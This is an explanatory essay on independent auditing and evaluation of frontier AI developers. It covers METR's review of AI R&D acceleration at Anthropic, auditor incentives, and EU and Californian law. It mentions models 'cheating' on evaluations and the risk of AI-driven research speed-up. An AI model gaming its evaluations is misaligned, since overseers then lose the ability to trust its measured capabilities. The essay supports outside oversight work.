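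Anthropic's next risk report, in August, received a worse review in one respect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low for the models of 15 July, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had also read a private version of the report, and KSL quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed a threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration".

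METR had unusually deep access for its review. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers interviewed Anthropic staff and examined the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain.

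Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 times. METR calculated 1.9 times from Anthropic's own index of test scores, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models. A developer can therefore understate its progress without saying anything false by reporting only on the products it sells.

METR's own estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index consists of tasks that are easy to mark, and models may be improving faster on these than on other work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make any later rate look fast. But progress could speed up further if Anthropic automates more of its research.

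### Are users good informants?

An AI company's customers and staff may be useful informants about its models, since they work with them every day. In 2025 METR tested how well users judge AI's effect on their own speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools.

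The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent, but it had increased it by 19 per cent. Outside experts had also predicted a reduction, economists by 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers by 38 per cent.

These programmers weren't selling the tools and had watched them work for hours, but they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. In Funder's model of accurate judgment, the relevant evidence wasn't available to them. METR had that evidence only because it randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, so it could compare similar tasks.

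The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and no longer holds in general. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and described it in February 2026, in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the first study now needed an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new participants needed 4 per cent less, although both confidence intervals included zero. Many programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed the work on which AI helped most. METR believed the true benefit was larger than its estimates but regarded the new data as weak evidence.

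The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae says that METR treated these answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence because employees had given them little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

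Suppose AI makes an analyst 12 times as fast at half of her work and does not affect the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes about 54, so she is only 1.8 times as fast overall. The staff may have been right about the tasks they had in mind when they answered, but a reader who took the figure of 12 as a measure of Anthropic's progress would greatly overestimate it.

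### Four levels of assurance

An outsider who has spent 11 weeks with a company's internal data can establish more than one who has run a single public test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such checks apart. In an audit, as they define it, a third party uses confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and also judges its systems and practices against suitable standards.

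| Level | How the auditor works | What the audit can establish | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, as the best existing practice |
| 2 | Sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | Proposed as the next goal for leading companies |
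| 3 | Takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | A fuller range of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet |
| 4 | Has enough access and evidence to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet |

At the first level, an auditor might find that a model fails a dangerous task but not know whether the company has a stronger model it hasn't mentioned. This kind of missing information caused the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 in Anthropic's case. METR's assessment seems closer to the second level because it covered unreleased models and included staff interviews, although Anthropic still supplied most of the evidence.

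Even with greater access, an auditor's findings can go out of date once the auditor leaves and the company changes its system. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. At Anthropic, two new internal models finished training between August and October, roughly when METR was studying the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, and new reviews after a major release or accident. Automated monitoring would cover what changes from day to day. Each finding should also state the conditions under which it holds, so that it lapses when those conditions are no longer met.

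They compare this with financial auditing, where companies already show confidential records to outsiders under strict terms. The comparison is limited because accountants have detailed standards for recording a sale, while researchers still disagree about how to count a model's cheating. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, and those organisations could gain influence if auditing became common. These authors therefore have a stake in the proposal, though that is no reason to dismiss it.

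### Who pays, who selects and who may publish

Auditors in other industries have sometimes given clients the results they wanted. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* that auditors reported only 7 per cent of factories as exceeding the limit for particles in smoke. When the researchers had independent teams measure the smoke again, 59 per cent exceeded it.

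The researchers then changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams re-measure some of the results. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories themselves polluted less. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

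Who pays for a check may by itself affect the result. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged companies for rating their bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* that Moody's gave the higher ratings during this period. After Standard & Poor's began charging companies in 1974, its ratings rose to match.

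The freedom to choose an inspector can have a similar effect. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined some 28 million car emissions tests in New York State and found that testing stations with more local competition were more lenient, probably because a driver whose car failed could switch to another station.

METR avoids the most obvious of these problems. KSL reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. However, it does accept free use of the companies' models, including for its own research and engineering, and it had access to Anthropic by invitation, not by legal right. An evaluator that depends on invitations has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies that invite it, though there is no sign that this influenced METR's findings, which embarrassed Anthropic at an awkward time.

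A company may be able to block publication of an outside evaluation even if it can't influence the findings. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The same terms applied when METR evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says that both parties understood the review to cover only confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

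How much a company's right to change or block outside reviews weakens a favourable one depends on how the company uses that right. Suppose an honest auditor approves 80 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, so approval is four times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. If the company can get half of the unfavourable reviews rewritten as favourable, approvals rise to 90 per cent of safe systems and 60 per cent of unsafe ones, and the ratio falls from 4 to 1.5. If it can only block half of the unfavourable reviews, the ratio for a published approval stays at 4. A missing review then becomes a bad sign, but only to readers who know that a review took place.

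METR's agreement with Anthropic partly addressed this problem. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

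Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the missing evidence makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing it would show competitors how to speed up their own research. His reason is plausible, since faster progress everywhere is the risk METR was studying. He acknowledged that the company also has a commercial reason to keep the evidence secret, and outsiders can't judge how much each reason mattered. A second auditor with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making the evidence public.

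Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and using standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They would also make people wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor, and they call for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The Gujarat experiment suggests that paying auditors from a central fund is worth trying.

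### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer their models in the EU. It presumes that a general-purpose model may pose risks to society as a whole if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, which gives it a legal reason to play down what the model can do.

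The Act does not generally require these developers to hire an outside auditor. But under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access to the model for the evaluation. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

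A code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further and asks developers of the most powerful models to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and, when they release a new model, to say how involved outside evaluators were in assessing its risks. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a model, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It can therefore punish a developer for concealing a dangerous ability, but not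 for honestly overlooking one. It does not require an audit, which might reveal abilities the developer missed.

Two other Californian bills concern auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and that developers with a certificate get some protection in lawsuits. If developers could choose among several certifiers, evidence from New York's testing stations suggests that some certifiers would compete by being lenient, so the state would need to re-test some certified models. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help outsiders find out who had examined a model, but it wouldn't require developers to agree to an examination.

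### What companies have promised

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that it has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

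Anthropic says it plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of research that Claude leads. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would match the commitment.

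Evaluators who stay could notice changes that a visiting auditor would miss, and several organisations with the same access could check one another's conclusions. They could also compare what staff say about Claude's work with the work itself. McCandlish says METR's assessment began earlier and is separate from this plan, so its findings don't show how the new arrangement will work. The evaluators would have no legal power to stay if Anthropic ended the arrangement, whereas the Commission can fine a developer that refuses it access to a model.
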